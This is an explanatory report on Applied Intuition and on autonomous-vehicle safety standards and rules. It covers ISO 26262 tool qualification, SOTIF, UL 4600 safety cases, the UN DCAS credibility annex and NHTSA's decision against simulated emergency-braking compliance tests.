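# Applied Intuition and autonomous-vehicle safety standards and regulation

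## Applied Intuition and the three safety standards

Applied Intuition, a software company in Sunnyvale, California, sells tools for simulating, testing and building automated vehicles, and has more recently begun to sell its own driving systems. Qasar Younis and Peter Ludwig founded it in 2017. According to Contrary Research's *Applied Intuition*, a profile for investors, the two had thought about starting a self-driving company in 2013 but concluded that only a carmaker or a very rich technology firm could afford it. After General Motors bought the developer Cruise in 2016, they decided to make the tools that all such developers would need. The main tool was a simulator, a program that builds a virtual road scene, feeds it to the driving software and records what the software does. In March 2022 the company bought Mechanical Simulation Corporation, whose program CarSim predicts how a real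 car moves when it steers or brakes. Applied Intuition (2022) noted in its announcement that many customers already ran CarSim together with Simian, its core simulator.

In August 2025 Applied Intuition (2025) launched a driver assistance system for passenger cars, which steers or brakes while the driver remains responsible. It advertised a "pathway" from there to an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task itself within stated conditions. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Applied Intuition launches Self-Driving System in Japan* reported that the product reached Japan in June 2026, after North America and Europe. For trucks, the company is working on a system that needs no driver at all, according to its job advertisement *System Safety Engineer, Autonomy Trucking*. By its own count, 18 of the top 20 carmakers are customers. They use its software to test whether their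 vehicles are safe, and Applied Intuition now also has to show that its own driving systems are safe.

### One hazard, three standards

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van in front of a self-driving car. The car may hit the child for different reasons, which separate standards address.

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failure of the brake controller. It is the standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from faults in electrical and electronic systems. The developer starts with a hazard analysis, which identifies dangers at the level of the whole vehicle and sets a safety goal for each (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). The rest of the series gives requirements for avoiding or controlling random failures, such as a chip that stops working, and systematic failures, such as a programming error present in every copy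 of the software. The standard is based on the assumption that the car would be safe if everything worked as specified.

The car may also hit the child when no part has broken. The camera delivers the picture that its makers intended, but low sun washes out the contrast and the software does not register a person. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers such cases. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, here the range of brightness that the camera can handle. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developer wrote down, such as a missing requirement that the car slow beside a van that could hide a child. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. If a radar detects the child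 anyway, the car can still brake. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road while a driver assistance system steers. Deliberate attacks on the vehicle's software fall under a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two properties: whether the developer knows of them, and whether they are hazardous. Applied to the child and the van, the four cells look like this:

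| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The child steps out at midday; the car has braked in every test | The child steps out in low sun; engineers have seen the camera miss it |
| **Unknown** | A combination of light, clothing and movement that nobody has tried, and that the car would handle | A combination that nobody has tried, and in which the car would hit the child |

Engineers can address known hazardous scenarios directly by changing the sensor, restricting the function so that it does not run in low sun, or handing control back to a driver, and then testing again. They also use testing to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios, which is harder because they have to discover each one before they can address it. Since nobody can list the scenarios that remain undiscovered, the developer also has to evaluate the residual risk. For this evaluation, ISO distinguishes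 an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, from a validation target, such as a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. A test can measure whether the system meets the target, but the developer has to argue that meeting it satisfies the criterion.

The developer now has fault analyses, camera tests and many simulated drives. UL 4600 deals with whether these together show that the vehicle is safe. Its subject is the safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. In the example, the claim that the car is acceptably safe on these streets would rest on narrower claims, each needing its own evidence: that the brakes rarely fail without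 warning, that the car detects a half-hidden child soon enough, and that it does so in low sun.

UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing and the qualification of software tools. According to UL's description, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research, which helped UL develop the standard, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020). According to a principal contributor's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the assessor must be independent but may come from inside the developer's company. The assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The resulting report gives the degree of conformity, and the developer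 may keep the safety case itself private. An outsider can therefore learn something about the argument for a vehicle's safety from its conformity to UL 4600, but not how large the risk is.

The standards also differ in which vehicles they cover. Driving automation is usually rated from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system watches the road, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system doesn't need that person within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. ISO 21448 applies from Level 1 to Level 5. UL 4600 covers driving without human supervision, which includes Levels 4 and 5 and the parts of Level 3 that do not involve the driver. Applied Intuition markets its passenger-car product as "L2++", a label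 that does not appear in ISO's table of levels. As long as a driver must supervise the car, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are the relevant standards for it, and UL 4600 matters mainly for the company's trucks.

All of these documents are still changing. ISO 26262 is in its second edition, published in 2018. On 14 October 2026, ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next edition of Part 8, which contains the rules on confidence in software tools. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the new series would be published in 2027. ISO has marked the first edition of ISO 21448, published in June 2022, for revision. The third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023, added coverage of autonomous trucks.

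Two newer documents supplement them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including how to set requirements for it and handle its data, as UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* explains. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems as a whole. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 alone are insufficient from Level 3 upwards. Although the scope of ISO 21448 extends to Level 5, each of those two standards deals only with certain causes of harm, so the safety of the whole vehicle still has to be argued separately.

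### Where the tests run, and who has to accept them

A developer can test the child scenario in simulation, without a real child and mostly without a real car. Engineers call this "in-the-loop" testing because the output of whatever they are testing, such as a brake command, goes back into the simulation and changes what happens next.

- In model-in-the-loop testing, a mathematical model of the braking logic runs against a model of the car and the street. No production code exists yet.
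- In software-in-the-loop testing, the real code replaces the model. It runs on ordinary computers, so a developer can run many variants of the scenario at once.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the code runs on the electronic unit that will go into the car, and the simulator supplies its sensor signals. This can expose a brake command that is correct but comes too late.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on a track or on rollers while the simulator adds a virtual child to what its sensors report.

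The introduction to ISO 21448 names the first three as ways of testing "selected SOTIF-relevant scenarios". It lists simulation alongside test-track and long-term vehicle testing, without ranking them.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding, so conforming to one does not in itself give a manufacturer permission to sell a car. Europe and Japan use type approval, in which an authority must confirm that a vehicle type meets the rules before it is sold. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can test the vehicle afterwards and order a recall. Simulator test results therefore reach an official before sale under type approval, but may never reach one under self-certification.

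### How Applied Intuition reads the standards

Applied Intuition set out its view in *ISO 26262, SOTIF, and Simulation in Autonomy Systems* (May 2020). The post builds on the V-model, the usual picture of vehicle development. The left arm of the V runs down from requirements for the whole vehicle to the design of individual pieces of software. The right arm runs back up through tests of those pieces, their integration and the complete system, so that each test sits opposite the specification it checks.

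In its post, Applied Intuition interprets ISO 26262 as recommending simulation at every level of the V-model. According to the company, engineers should use simulation during unit and integration tests to evaluate requirements, measure performance and inject faults, which means deliberately breaking a component, such as the brake controller, to see how the rest of the system responds. System tests call for hardware-in-the-loop simulation. For SOTIF, the company gives simulation the wider task of identifying hazards and tracing their root causes, and it infers that a simulation platform must be able to create and run millions of scenarios quickly.

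From this the company derives a list of requirements for a simulator. It must give identical results for a well-defined scenario on different computers. Otherwise, if the car fails to detect the child in one run and brakes in the next, an engineer cannot tell whether new code made the difference. It must support traceability, so that a team can trace a requirement to its tests and a failure back to the requirement. Its fidelity must be configurable, because the low-sun case needs a detailed model of the camera, while a test of the braking logic needs only simple mathematics and much less computing. The platform should also make complex scenes easy to build, test subsystems separately and connect to real hardware. The post recommends common file formats, OpenDRIVE for road maps and OpenSCENARIO for the movements of traffic, partly so that regulators can understand how carmakers test.

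Much of this is sensible engineering, but it is a vendor's interpretation, and the post ends by saying that the company's own platform supports the requirements. Its definitions are also looser than ISO's. The post describes functional safety as dealing with "known component failures", although ISO 26262 also covers undiscovered design errors. It describes SOTIF as dealing with unforeseen scenarios, although ISO 21448 has a full clause on evaluating known ones. The emphasis on unforeseen scenarios favours a tool that can generate millions of them.

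The 2020 post does not mention UL 4600, which had come out about six weeks earlier. Applied Intuition's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) gave the safety case a prominent role. The company called the existing regulatory frameworks "relatively lightweight" and advised developers to write a safety case more rigorous than those frameworks require, drawing on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as well as UN rules and consumer crash-test programmes. Developers remain responsible for the evidence for each claim. The company also wrote that every programme needs to publish its safety case, which goes further than UL 4600.

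The same post criticises the V-model because it depends on developers fully understanding the operational design domain before design begins. Developers of automated vehicles learn much about that domain from testing, so Applied Intuition recommends several small passes through the V instead of one large one. S&P Global AutoTechInsight likewise says that continuous, simulation-heavy testing is reshaping the V-model but not replacing it.

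In July 2022 the company turned this advice into a handbook on verification and validation. Applied Intuition's (2022) summary groups development programmes by maturity. Early programmes have defined their operational design domain but keep requirements in spreadsheets, rely heavily on closed test tracks and may only count their tests. Middle-stage programmes, more than about two years from commercial deployment, combine simulation with track tests, increase their hardware and road testing, and count tests by category of scenario. Late programmes, one or two years from deployment, use every test environment but run most of their tests in simulation. They also measure coverage more strictly, including how much of a scenario's parameter space they have explored. For the child and the van, that would mean the range of walking speeds, distances and sun angles.

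The handbook gives cost and scale as its reasons for moving most tests into simulation, and the summary does not present that share as required by any standard. The share is also measured in runs. Because each simulated run costs so little, a programme could do nearly all its tests in simulation and still depend on a small number of road tests for its most important evidence.

### Supporting a standard, certifying a tool, approving a vehicle

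A company can connect a simulator with a safety standard in several ways, which are easy to confuse. The weakest claim is that the tool supports work under the standard. Applied Intuition's *Verification and validation*, a current product page, offers software to manage requirements, generate scenarios and maintain a "live safety case". A carmaker may well use this software to prepare evidence for ISO 21448 or UL 4600, but it can do so without any outside body having examined the software or the car.

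A certificate for the tool means more because an outside body has examined the software against a standard's rules for tools, as one did with Applied Intuition's simulator under ISO 26262. The certificate concerns how far a developer can trust the tool for given uses. A car tested in a certified simulator can still fail, for example by not braking for a child.

A vehicle's compliance is a separate matter that depends on its own design, evidence and safety case. Gatik, a developer of driverless trucks, took a step in this process when the German testing company TÜV SÜD validated the safety-case and functional-safety phases of its assessment framework, as Automated Warehouse reported in *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD*. Applied Intuition's advertisement for a truck safety engineer lists knowledge of ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 as a qualification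 and contributing to the product's safety case as a duty. Neither the advertisement nor the product page mentions a UL 4600 certificate or completed assessment.

Applied Intuition also uses its simulation tools on its own products, and in October 2025 it published a post about evaluating its driving system with its neural simulator. Because UL 4600 includes tool qualification, a safety case for the company's trucks that relied on such results would have to justify trust in a simulator the company built, and the assessor could be one of its own employees.

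## What certifying a simulator shows

A developer who relies on simulated tests needs to know whether the simulator works as specified and whether it matches reality closely enough for the decision at hand. A simulator can pass one check and fail the other. For example, if the specification includes a simple tyre model that ignores water on the road, a simulator that implements it correctly will still predict too short a stopping distance in the rain. ISO 26262 has rules on whether a developer can trust a tool to work as specified. For driver assistance systems, a UN regulation has an annex on how well a simulation must match reality. Applied Intuition holds a certificate connected with each.

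### How ISO 26262 classifies a tool

Clause 11 of Part 8 contains the rules for software tools, which Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* summarises for engineers. The developer starts from a particular use of the tool and works out what would happen if the tool malfunctioned.

Suppose an update to the driving software contains an error that delays the brake command by half a second whenever the camera tracks two people at once. If a child steps out from behind a parked van while a parent stands on the pavement, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel about seven metres further because of the delay and hit the child. But the simulator has a bug that applies the brakes as soon as the driving software detects the child, without waiting for the brake command. It therefore reports that the car stopped in time, and the developer releases the update.

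The developer first rates the tool impact (TI). TI1 applies if the developer can argue that no malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or leave one undetected. A program that only draws charts for a presentation might qualify. All other uses are TI2. This use is TI2 because the simulator's bug concealed a braking error.

The developer then rates the tool error detection (TD), which is the confidence that the tool's wrong output will be prevented or caught. If engineers repeat every braking scenario on a track with separate timing equipment, their confidence can be high (TD1). If they repeat only a well-chosen sample, it may be medium (TD2). TD3 covers everything else. In the example, the rating is TD3 because no later test involves two people, so nobody would notice the delay.

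The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1: high confidence of detection | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1: the tool cannot introduce or miss a safety-related error** | TCL 1 | TCL 1 | TCL 1 |
| **TI2: it could** | TCL 1 | TCL 2 | TCL 3 |

The simulator in the example falls into TCL 3. If the developer repeated every scenario on the track, the simulator would fall into TCL 1 and need no qualification, even with the same bug. The level therefore measures how much a developer depends on the tool in a given use. A developer can lower the level by adding checks, such as running the same scenarios in a second, independently written simulator and comparing the results.

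Uses in TCL 2 and TCL 3 require qualification, for which ISO 26262 recommends four methods:

- Increased confidence from use: the developer shows that the tool has already worked for the same purpose under similar conditions.
- Evaluation of the development process: an assessor checks how the supplier built the tool against a recognised standard.
- Validation of the tool: the supplier or user runs tests to show that the relevant errors do not occur, or that users will detect them.
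- Development under a safety standard: the supplier built the tool itself according to ISO 26262 or a similar standard.

The choice of method depends on the TCL and on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the system under development. ASILs run from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements. Developers assign them to hazards based on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. For a TCL 3 tool used on an ASIL D system, ISO 26262 recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard more strongly than relying on its past use or reviewing its development process.

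### The Simian certificate

Applied Intuition (2021) announced in November that TÜV Nord, a German testing company, had certified Simian to TCL 3 and qualified it for developing ASIL D systems. TÜV Nord assessed the core simulator and its integration process. It examined Applied Intuition's software development process, requirements, implementation, and verification and validation process. The announcement does not state which of the four ISO methods TÜV Nord applied.

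The company described TCL 3 as "the highest of three confidence levels". The level marks the uses in which an undetected tool error would be most dangerous and qualification matters most, though the description is easy to misread as a top grade for quality. The announcement also stated that tools used to detect safety-related errors require TCL 3. Under the standard, such a tool has an impact rating of TI2, but it reaches TCL 3 only if later checks are unlikely to catch its mistakes.

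The certificate still has value. TÜV Nord judged Simian suitable for the most demanding class of use, on systems with the strictest integrity level, so customers can give it a larger role than an unqualified tool, whose results they would have to check by other means. Adam Leeper, an engineering manager at Applied Intuition, said that customers who use Simian avoid the long and complicated work of certifying a simulator they wrote or took from an open-source project. His argument is reasonable, because an assessor needs access to a supplier's source code, requirements and test records, and having one assessor examine them once is more efficient than having every carmaker try. A carmaker that writes its own simulator has to produce that evidence itself.

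A tool certificate cannot replace the user's own qualification work, borsem warned in *SGS TüV Saar Certification and ISO 26262:2018*, a post on the blog of Siemens, which sells a certified tool of its own. The user must at least confirm that the certificate's statements hold for its own case. A carmaker using Simian would have to check that its version of the simulator, its settings and its use of the tool match what TÜV Nord assessed. It would also have to classify any other program connected to the simulator, such as CarSim.

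Tool qualification also doesn't show whether a simulated camera produces the images a real camera would. A simulator with no programming errors could still model low sun poorly.

### How the UN annex compares simulation with reality

*UN Regulation No 171*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations on international vehicle rules, took effect in September 2024. It sets the type-approval rules for Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS), which assist the driver by both steering and controlling speed for a sustained time. Annex 5 covers how to assess the credibility of a virtual toolchain, meaning all the simulation tools and models that a manufacturer uses together to produce test results. Most of the annex consists of recommendations, worded with "should" rather than "shall".

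An example with invented numbers shows how the assessment works. A carmaker wants to use simulation to show that its system stops for a pedestrian. It measures the distance from the point at which the pedestrian comes into view to the point at which the car stands still. In the simplest model, that distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car travels 6.9 metres before braking and 12.1 metres while braking. The total is 19.0 metres.

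**Scope and assumptions.** The carmaker describes the whole toolchain, how it will use the results and where the models stop being valid. In this example, it would state that the model assumes constant deceleration and a level road. It also has to justify how much disagreement between simulation and reality it will tolerate. Suppose it decides in advance on a limit of 1.5 metres.

**Data pedigree.** The carmaker records where its measurements came from, how good they are and how it used them to adjust the models. It must be able to trace each simulated result to the inputs and the software version that produced it. If a model includes randomness, such as in how pedestrians move, engineers should still be able to repeat a run exactly.

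The annex adapts an idea from ISO 26262 and rates the **criticality** of each model or tool by its influence on the driver assistance system and by the consequences of a wrong decision. A tool that rates high on both needs a full credibility assessment, one that rates low on both needs none, and the assessor decides the cases in between. The braking model in the example would need the full assessment, because an error in it could lead the carmaker to approve a car that hits people.

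**Code and calculation.** The carmaker then checks the software for errors. The formula gives an exact answer for this simple case, so a simulator that returned 17 metres from the same inputs would have a fault in its code. Numerical errors need a separate check, because a simulator advances in small steps of time. At 50 km/h, the car moves 1.4 metres in a 0.1-second step, and the computed stopping point can be wrong by a similar amount unless the carmaker uses shorter steps or a more precise method.

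In a sensitivity analysis, engineers change one input at a time to find out which ones matter most. An extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance, and reducing the deceleration by 0.5 m/s² adds 0.8 metres. The carmaker should therefore measure the delay especially carefully.

**Comparison with physical tests.** The carmaker runs the same tests on a track, several times each, and compares the averages:

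| Invented test | Simulated distance | Average on the track | Difference | Within 1.5 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 30 km/h | 8.5 m | 8.9 m | 0.4 m | Yes |
| Dry road, 50 km/h | 19.0 m | 20.0 m | 1.0 m | Yes |
| Wet road, 50 km/h | 24.5 m | 27.0 m | 2.5 m | No |

These results support using the simulator on dry roads at up to 50 km/h. For wet roads, the carmaker has to either correct the tyre model and compare it with new track runs, or leave wet roads out of its simulated evidence. The assessor audits the documents and may test the complete toolchain. If the simulated and physical results disagree too much, the assessor may ask the carmaker to repeat either set of tests.

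Even on a dry road, the simulator stops the car one metre too early at 50 km/h. Suppose the carmaker knows the delay only to within 0.1 seconds and the deceleration only to within 0.5 m/s². A cautious team could add the three effects to get a safety margin of 3.2 metres (1.0 + 1.4 + 0.8). It would reject any simulated run in which the car stopped less than 3.2 metres from the pedestrian, even if there was no collision. UNECE tells manufacturers to introduce proper margins but gives no formula. Another team might choose a smaller margin, arguing that errors in the delay and the deceleration already explain part of the one-metre difference.

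The comparison in this example could also mislead if all the track runs took place at midday. In low sun, the real camera might need 0.3 seconds longer than the simulated one to detect a person. At 50 km/h, the car would travel another 4.2 metres in that time, more than the whole safety margin. The annex therefore calls for validation scenarios that cover the system's declared limits as far as possible. It also lets manufacturers validate the sensor models, the vehicle model and the combined system separately or together.

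### When simulated tests count

A simulator that passes a credibility assessment can provide supporting evidence, but it does not replace the physical tests. The introduction to Regulation 171 lists an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars after sale. In addition to the road tests, the manufacturer must supply evidence of how the system behaves in relevant scenarios, which UNECE says can come from virtual testing, for example. If a relevant scenario does not come up during the road tests, the manufacturer must provide evidence from its own validation that satisfies the approval authority.

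This evidence matters most for dangerous situations. In one of the prescribed track tests, a pedestrian dummy crosses the car's path at 5 km/h, and further runs use other speeds, other angles and a dummy of a different size. The public-road tests leave out safety-critical scenarios. To judge how the car would respond to a small child running out in low sun, an authority may therefore depend partly on the manufacturer's simulations.

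Applied Intuition's *Navigating DCAS Regulations* (2025) described this division fairly. The company told carmakers to expect physical tests for the scenarios in the regulation, with virtual tests permitted for some that are hard to reproduce, after a credibility assessment. It also advertised a database of simulated versions of these scenarios. Carmakers can use the database to find failures before the official test, but they still have to put the car through that test.

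The regulation has changed since then, mainly in what it allows the cars to do. The version in force since 26 September 2025, published in Spanish as UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), keeps the same combination of audits, physical tests and monitoring, and still has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the parties adopted a further 02 series of amendments that month. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by ETSC, a road-safety group critical of the change, reports that the new rules let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The driver may have hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere.

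During the negotiations, China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions had provided sufficient safety, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and did not correct safety deficiencies. Norway also objected that the wider permissions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. A car that may decide to overtake on its own can get into more kinds of traffic situations than one that waits for the driver, and a manufacturer cannot stage all of them on a track, so pressure to rely on simulation is likely to grow.

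Regulators have begun to discuss whether to allow virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones across UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows these negotiations, reported that participants at a workshop left several matters open, including levels of credibility, the handling of uncertainty and safety margins, and the qualifications that authorities and testing companies would need.

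### The VIVALDI certificate

On 19 August 2026 Applied Intuition (2026) announced that its development platform had earned a VIVALDI certificate from TÜV SÜD. VIVALDI, or Virtual Validation Readiness Index, is a scheme for assessing whether a simulation platform is suitable for safety-critical testing. DLR's *Research Verification and Validation* describes a separate German research project, also called VIVALDI, that worked with Japanese researchers on a virtual validation toolchain.

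By the company's account, TÜV SÜD audited documents and carried out technical evaluations on site. It assessed over 100 requirements in four areas: scenario generation and coverage, test management and reporting, data integrity and auditability, and simulation determinism and scalability. The platform met or exceeded the requirements in every area. The announcement does not list the individual requirements, but the four areas can be compared with the main topics of Annex 5:

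| Topic in Annex 5 | Related VIVALDI area | What the vehicle maker still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable data and software versions | Data integrity and auditability; test management and reporting | Records of its own measurements, models and settings |
| Repeatable runs | Simulation determinism and scalability | Evidence that runs stay repeatable with its own driving software connected |
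| Validation scenarios | Scenario generation and coverage | Scenarios that cover the declared limits of its own system |
| Sensitivity analysis and comparison with physical tests | None by name | Track and road measurements with its own sensors, brakes and tyres |
| Uncertainty and safety margins | None by name | Error estimates and margins for its own tests |

The areas match the parts of Annex 5 that concern orderly, repeatable and well-documented testing. Some of the 100 requirements may also cover how closely simulated results match physical ones, but TÜV SÜD could not have compared the platform with a car that a customer had not yet built. In the stopping-distance example, the certificate could support the claim that the simulator gives 19.0 metres every time and stores the result properly. The carmaker would still need its own track tests to find that the true distance is 20 metres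 on a dry road and 27 on a wet one.

Applied Intuition tells customers that its simulation tools are "already credibility-assessed" and that they can work on their safety case "instead of spending months defending tooling choices". The regulation partly supports this. Annex 5 recommends that a manufacturer using outside products explain how it gained confidence in their quality, and a certificate from TÜV SÜD is a good way to do so. The annex also allows manufacturers to reuse results from earlier credibility assessments. A carmaker could avoid much of the work that is the same for every customer.

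Annex 5 ties a toolchain's credibility to its use in assessing a particular driver assistance system within that system's limits. The manufacturer must show that the toolchain suits that purpose and that its staff are competent to use it, and the approval authority then decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The phrase "already credibility-assessed" therefore goes too far if it suggests that the assessment is complete. The announcement does not mention an authority that has accepted the certificate.

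On 7 October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, an international scheme for this kind of assessment that applies to virtual test environments for automated driving systems (ISO, 2026). Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that the scheme covers how a simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the result to support an application under the new UN regulation on automated driving systems, but they must still meet the regulation's own requirements. According to the draft scope published by ISO, the scheme does not cover validating individual sensor or vehicle models, so a manufacturer would still have to compare its simulated camera with the real one.

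## What Applied Intuition asked of regulators, and what the rules allow

The UN regulation on driver assistance lets a manufacturer show simulated results to an approval authority before its cars go on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve them before sale. In the summer of 2023, Applied Intuition asked NHTSA to allow for simulation in the safety ratings it publishes for car buyers and in the tests it uses to enforce a new standard for automatic emergency braking.

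The company had a commercial interest in both requests. If federal tests included simulation, NHTSA and every carmaker selling in the United States would need a simulator. Applied Intuition did not hide this interest. It told NHTSA that 17 of the top 20 carmakers relied on its software, and it promoted its products in both submissions. Other companies also argued for rules that suited their businesses. Luminar, which made laser sensors for cars, wanted more demanding braking tests, while several carmakers wanted easier ones.

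### Predicted results in the safety ratings

NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program awards new cars up to five stars. Carmakers can still sell a car with a poor rating, but buyers can see the rating. In 2023 NHTSA proposed to rate how well cars protect pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, using results that carmakers would report themselves. Applied Intuition (2023) recommended that carmakers submit results predicted by a model as well as results from physical tests. It argued that predictions would allow more tests in a wider range of scenarios.

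The company could have made a better argument for the proposal. If a carmaker files both a predicted and a physical result for the same test, NHTSA can see how far apart they are. After enough of these pairs, it would know how much to trust that carmaker's predictions for tests nobody ran physically.

The company's supporting evidence was less convincing. It cited data sets that its CarSim program had produced for European emergency-braking tests, which measure whether a car stops before it reaches a pedestrian. But a pedestrian-protection rating also depends on how badly the bonnet and bumper injure someone the car hits, which is a different modelling problem. Applied Intuition also suggested that its products could both generate the data that carmakers report and help NHTSA verify them. If both sides used the same program, an error in its tyre model would appear in both the carmaker's figures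 and the agency's check.

In September 2025 NHTSA postponed planned updates to its car ratings until the 2027 model year, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). A group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that the agency had not published its procedures for pedestrian crash tests. Without a settled physical procedure, carmakers also had nothing to check a prediction against. The updates included driver assistance features such as blind-spot warning and pedestrian emergency braking, which NHTSA covered in a separate decision. In that decision, NHTSA described a rating system for crash avoidance as still in development.

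### The request for virtual braking tests

An automatic emergency braking system applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted, or adds force when the driver brakes too gently. In June 2023 NHTSA proposed to require such systems on all new light vehicles and to check them on a test track. Applied Intuition (2023) supported the requirement and asked the agency to add virtual tests to the compliance procedure:

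| | Physical tests NHTSA proposed | Cases Applied Intuition wanted to add |
|---|---|---|
| **Other vehicles** | A car ahead that has stopped, drives more slowly or brakes | Lane changes, turns and crossings at an angle; a car that cuts in; a car that pulls away to reveal a stopped one |
| **People** | An adult or child who crosses the car's path, stands in it or walks along it | Cyclists, skateboarders, people pushing prams or shopping trolleys, and more variation in size and behaviour |
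| **Obstructed views** | A child hidden from view | Parked cars, road cones and construction equipment |
| **False activation** | A steel plate on the road; a gap between two stationary cars | Birds, debris and other road or weather conditions |

False activation means that the car brakes when there is no danger, which can cause the driver behind to run into it.

Applied Intuition called simulation a complement to physical tests. It pointed out that a simulator does not depend on daylight, weather or an available track, so a vehicle could go through thousands of runs. Simulation could also add cases that would be dangerous or expensive to stage physically.

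Two points in the public record support the case for more runs. In NHTSA's research, two cars did better against a stopped vehicle at 48 km/h than at 40 km/h. A tester who tried only the higher speed would have missed the weakness, and simulation makes it easy to try every speed in between. ASC, an industry group that opposed the false-activation tests, argued that a carmaker could program a car to pass any specific test. A large set of scenarios that changes from year to year would be much harder to prepare for.

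But Applied Intuition did not explain in its submission how NHTSA would establish that a simulated car behaves like the real one, including who would supply the model of each car, how closely the model would have to match track results, and what would happen when the two conflicted. The company referred to the "maturity and sophistication" of simulation software, including its own. It also noted that carmakers already used such software to prepare for European safety ratings, but their use of it in development does not show that a regulator can enforce the law with it.

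Applied Intuition also opposed an alternative that NHTSA had suggested, which would have let carmakers keep documents showing that they had followed a sound process to prevent false braking, instead of passing the two false-activation tests. NHTSA gave ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as examples of process standards. Applied Intuition argued that this option would make a system's performance harder to prove than testing would. The company sells software that helps carmakers work to both standards, so the documentation option might have brought it business too. Its argument was sound, because a carmaker can follow a careful process and still build a car that brakes for a steel plate.

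A third option would have required cars to record data whenever the system braked hard. Applied Intuition replied that simulation could help analyse the records for false alarms, and that companies like itself were well placed to assist.

### NHTSA's answer

NHTSA answered Applied Intuition by name in its final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (May 2024). It accepted that carmakers use simulation to develop braking systems, but found simulation unsuitable for compliance testing "at this time". NHTSA would have to know that its virtual scenarios represented the real world and that the results would match those of an actual vehicle. "Neither condition currently exists," it wrote. It also lacked the research to develop a simulator for compliance testing.

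NHTSA's pass mark makes the second condition especially demanding, because the car must not touch the vehicle or pedestrian dummy at all. In one series of track tests, a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid followed another car at 80 km/h with a gap of 12 metres, and the car ahead braked at half the acceleration of gravity. The Corolla avoided contact in two of five runs and touched the target in the other three, at about 5 km/h or less. A simulator could predict the Corolla's braking quite accurately and still be wrong about whether it would touch the target. If the simulator produced the same result on every run, it would also miss the variation between the two passes and the three failures, unless engineers had found out what varied and put it into the model.

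NHTSA also gave practical reasons. It aims to buy its test cars on the open market without telling the manufacturer, so that it gets the same product as any other customer. To simulate a car's braking system, it would probably need proprietary details from the company it is checking. A carmaker could supply a sealed copy of its software, but NHTSA would then have to confirm that the copy matched the software in the cars for sale, and the most direct way to do that is to test a car.

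These objections apply to NHTSA's own enforcement tests. The rule does not stop a carmaker from relying on simulation while it develops a system, but the finished car has to pass on the track if NHTSA tests it.

The agency also declined requests for more physical scenarios, including one from Consumer Reports for a test in which the car ahead appears suddenly. Before adding a scenario, NHTSA considers its safety benefit, whether carmakers can meet the requirement, whether the test is practical and safe to run, and whether the market would bring the improvement without a rule. For crashes other than rear-end collisions, it said the data and technologies were not yet available to support a requirement. Simulation would make such tests cheaper and safer to run, but it would not by itself provide the crash data to show that a test with a skateboarder, for example, is worth requiring for every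 new car.

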